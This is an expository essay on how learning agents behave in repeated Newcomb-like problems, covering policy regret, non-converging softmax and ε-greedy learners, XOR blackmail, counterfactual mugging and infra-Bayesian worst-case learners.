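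Cooling a softmax learner slowly doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, but a softmax learner close to that policy moves away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They suspect the same is true in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would score 0 a round, because the opponent would always play rock too, but paper would then look better. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching their preferred action, staying with each one longer than the last.

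A learner that never settles isn't always worse off. Suppose an ε-greedy learner faces Newcomb's problem with the predictor that reads p, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff so far. The box is nearly always full, so each trial of two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. Eventually two-boxing has the higher average and the learner switches. The predictor sees the new policy and almost certainly leaves the box empty, so the learner gets $1,000 instead of about $1,000,000. That one round cancels the extra money from 999 trials, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

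So the learner's policy doesn't converge, but its share of one-boxing can approach 100% as trials become rarer. This is compatible with a result of Bell and colleagues about how often learners take each act in the long run. A learner can keep trying an act that looks better and still almost never take it, provided the act pays less once it becomes the learner's usual choice. But if two-boxing has the higher average from the start, the box is usually empty, trials of one-boxing pay almost nothing, and the learner stays with two-boxing. Early luck can therefore change the learner's earnings by nearly a million dollars a round.

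### Why ordinary regret misleads

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what some alternative would have earned. The usual definition changes the act in each round but keeps the learner's earlier acts fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this definition makes little sense when an opponent reacts to the learner's acts, because it evaluates the alternative acts as if the opponent were still reacting to the original ones.

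Ordinary regret ranks the two options the wrong way round against the predictor that copies the last act. Someone who always two-boxes finds the opaque box empty from round two on, yet she has zero regret, because one-boxing would have earned her $1,000 less in every round with the same box contents. Someone who always one-boxes has a regret of $1,000 a round, because the opaque box would still have been full if she had taken both.

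Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by following another sequence of acts from the start, with the opponent reacting to that sequence. In their main results, each alternative sequence repeats a single act. If we leave out the first opaque box, always one-boxing earns $999 million over 1,000 rounds and always two-boxing earns $1 million. The two-boxer's policy regret is therefore $998 million, and the one-boxer's is zero.

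*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. This example also shows that it doesn't, because the one-boxer has no policy regret but $1,000 of ordinary regret for every round she plays.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every possible opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the learner's first act. Suppose the learner is equally likely to begin with either of two acts. The opponent picks one of them and, if the learner begins with it, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. On average the learner suffers half the possible loss, though it would have lost nothing by repeating the other act from the start. Its ordinary regret is zero because its acts after round one don't affect its losses.

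An agent can learn how to act if the predictor remembers only a limited number of recent acts. It can repeat each act for longer than the predictor's memory and treat the whole run as a single trial. Suppose the predictor copies the last act. If the agent one-boxes ten times in a row, at least nine of the boxes will be full, and it will average at least $900,000 per round. If it two-boxes ten times instead, at most one will be full, and it will average no more than $101,000. The learner that ignored delayed rewards in the earlier comparison can therefore learn to one-box by trying each act ten times in a row.

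For problems with a fixed list of acts, this method keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3). According to *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019), no method can guarantee slower growth in general against opponents with limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the order of √T under stronger assumptions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

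Arora assumes that the opponent reacts to the learner's current and recent policies by a fixed rule, and that small changes in policy produce only small changes in the reaction. A predictor that fills the box with probability p meets this condition. One that fills it only when p is above 50% does not, because a tiny change in p can determine whether the box is full. The learner chooses a policy using the most favourable model consistent with its data, and keeps that policy until the data refute the model or a time limit runs out. It can therefore find out what a whole policy earns, unlike the learner that compared acts within each batch. Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory fades at a steady rate but never ends.

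### Does repetition settle Newcomb's problem?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argues that decision theorists are wrong to assume that the agent already has a model of its situation. EDT needs a probability distribution and CDT needs a causal graph, but neither theory explains how an agent could learn one. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly has a chance to learn a model. Kosoy observes that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner will then learn to one-box. It learns from correlations, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as an effect of its choice.

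This is true of a predictor that tracks the learner's actual act. Kosoy recognises that a predictor responding to the *probability* of each act is harder to learn about. Many of the learners that Bell and colleagues study can end up two-boxing against such a predictor, so learning from experience doesn't favour one-boxing in general.

A causal decision theorist can also deny that the learner has discovered a cause. To test whether it has, the learner would need trials that the predictor couldn't foresee, and there are none if the predictor can foresee even the learner's random choices. Kosoy therefore asks what kind of learner would count as a causal agent, since no learner can set its own actions from outside.

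Learners that average rewards often behave as EDT recommends, which isn't always profitable. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* discusses a case called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the agent $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the agent will do. His letter says that either there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. He sends it only if this is true.

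Among agents who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. A learner that averages these losses will come to pay. But paying can't get rid of termites, and a policy of paying brings a letter 99% of the time. It costs

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

a round, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

Reward learning fails in the opposite direction in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that always pays when asked earns $4,950 a round on average. A learner that considers only what follows each payment learns to refuse and earns nothing, because each payment loses $100 and the $10,000 comes only in rounds when it isn't asked to pay.

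### Predictors that update only between rounds

Abram Demski and Kosoy have discussed what a learner should do if it cares very little about the future. They agree on the case where the predictor starts with a fixed or random guess and revises it only between rounds. One-boxing can then help the agent only in later rounds, so an agent that discounts those rounds steeply enough should two-box.

They disagree about predictors that are already accurate in the first round. Demski imagines one that has the agent's source code and analyzes it before the game begins. An agent that would one-box then gets more money from the first round, so he doesn't think steep discounting justifies two-boxing. He adds that future rewards give an agent no reason to one-box in the last such problem it expects to meet, and that backward induction can extend this difficulty to earlier rounds. Kosoy replies that the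 agent would have to learn that the predictor is accurate from the start, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and that it would then also learn that one-boxing goes with full boxes.

Demski also considers an agent that can think faster than its predictor. If the agent deliberates at length before choosing, the predictor may be unable to follow its reasoning. He suggests that the agent could practise on smaller problems and learn to decide early in cases where it benefits from being predictable. In a related proposal by Kosoy, the agent learns that if it avoids long calculations and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. In both proposals, the agent learns which ways of thinking lead to good forecasts, as well as which acts lead to good outcomes.

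### Learning about a policy's worst case

Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for learners whose hypotheses don't fully describe the world. Such a learner uses sets of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to predictors by making the policy the predictor expects part of the description of each possible situation. If the agent departs from that policy, the situation is contradictory and drops out of the worst-case calculation.

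In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that one-boxes rules out the situation in which the predictor expected it to two-box, so its worst case is a full box, while the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000. A learner that includes this problem among its hypotheses must therefore converge to one-boxing to have low regret. An agent using the same method refuses the blackmailer and pays in counterfactual mugging, which are the better policies in those problems.

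A learner that judges policies by their worst case fails in the transparent-box problem, where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the money. Suppose the agent would one-box, but the predictor expects it to two-box. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent never faces the choice that would contradict the forecast. The worst case is therefore an empty box whatever the agent would do on seeing a full one, and the learner has no reason to adopt the better policy of one-boxing.

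A slightly unreliable predictor removes this obstacle. Suppose it fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. The agent then has a 1% chance each round to refute that expectation. The mistaken expectation has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds and a less than 1% chance of lasting 500. With enough rounds, one-boxing on seeing the money is the policy with the best worst case.

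Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this type in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that reads the agent's policy. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below. This is the best policy in each case and agrees with Lewis's formula. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested how it chooses policies, not whether it can learn how a predictor works.

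Another experiment shows that caution can increase regret. The agent had to choose repeatedly between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gave a higher reward occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly gave safe worlds a 99% probability. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

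### When the predictor is learning too

At the start, a predictor may know as little about the agent as the agent knows about the predictor. Game theorists have shown that two players can learn to predict each other if each initially assigns positive probability to the other's actual strategy. Finding a set of strategies for which this holds is difficult, because a player's best strategy depends on predicting an opponent who is trying to predict that player.

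*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) claims to have found such a set. Its solution is limit-computable, meaning that a program can get closer and closer to it but can never determine how close it is. The claim appears to conflict with an earlier result that players will almost never learn to predict each other if small random amounts alter their payoffs. The paper replies that its set contains only as many strategies as there are whole numbers, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real amounts.

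Even if the agent and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy learned to predict each other perfectly, they could still settle into a pattern where the agent two-boxes and the forecaster leaves the opaque box empty.
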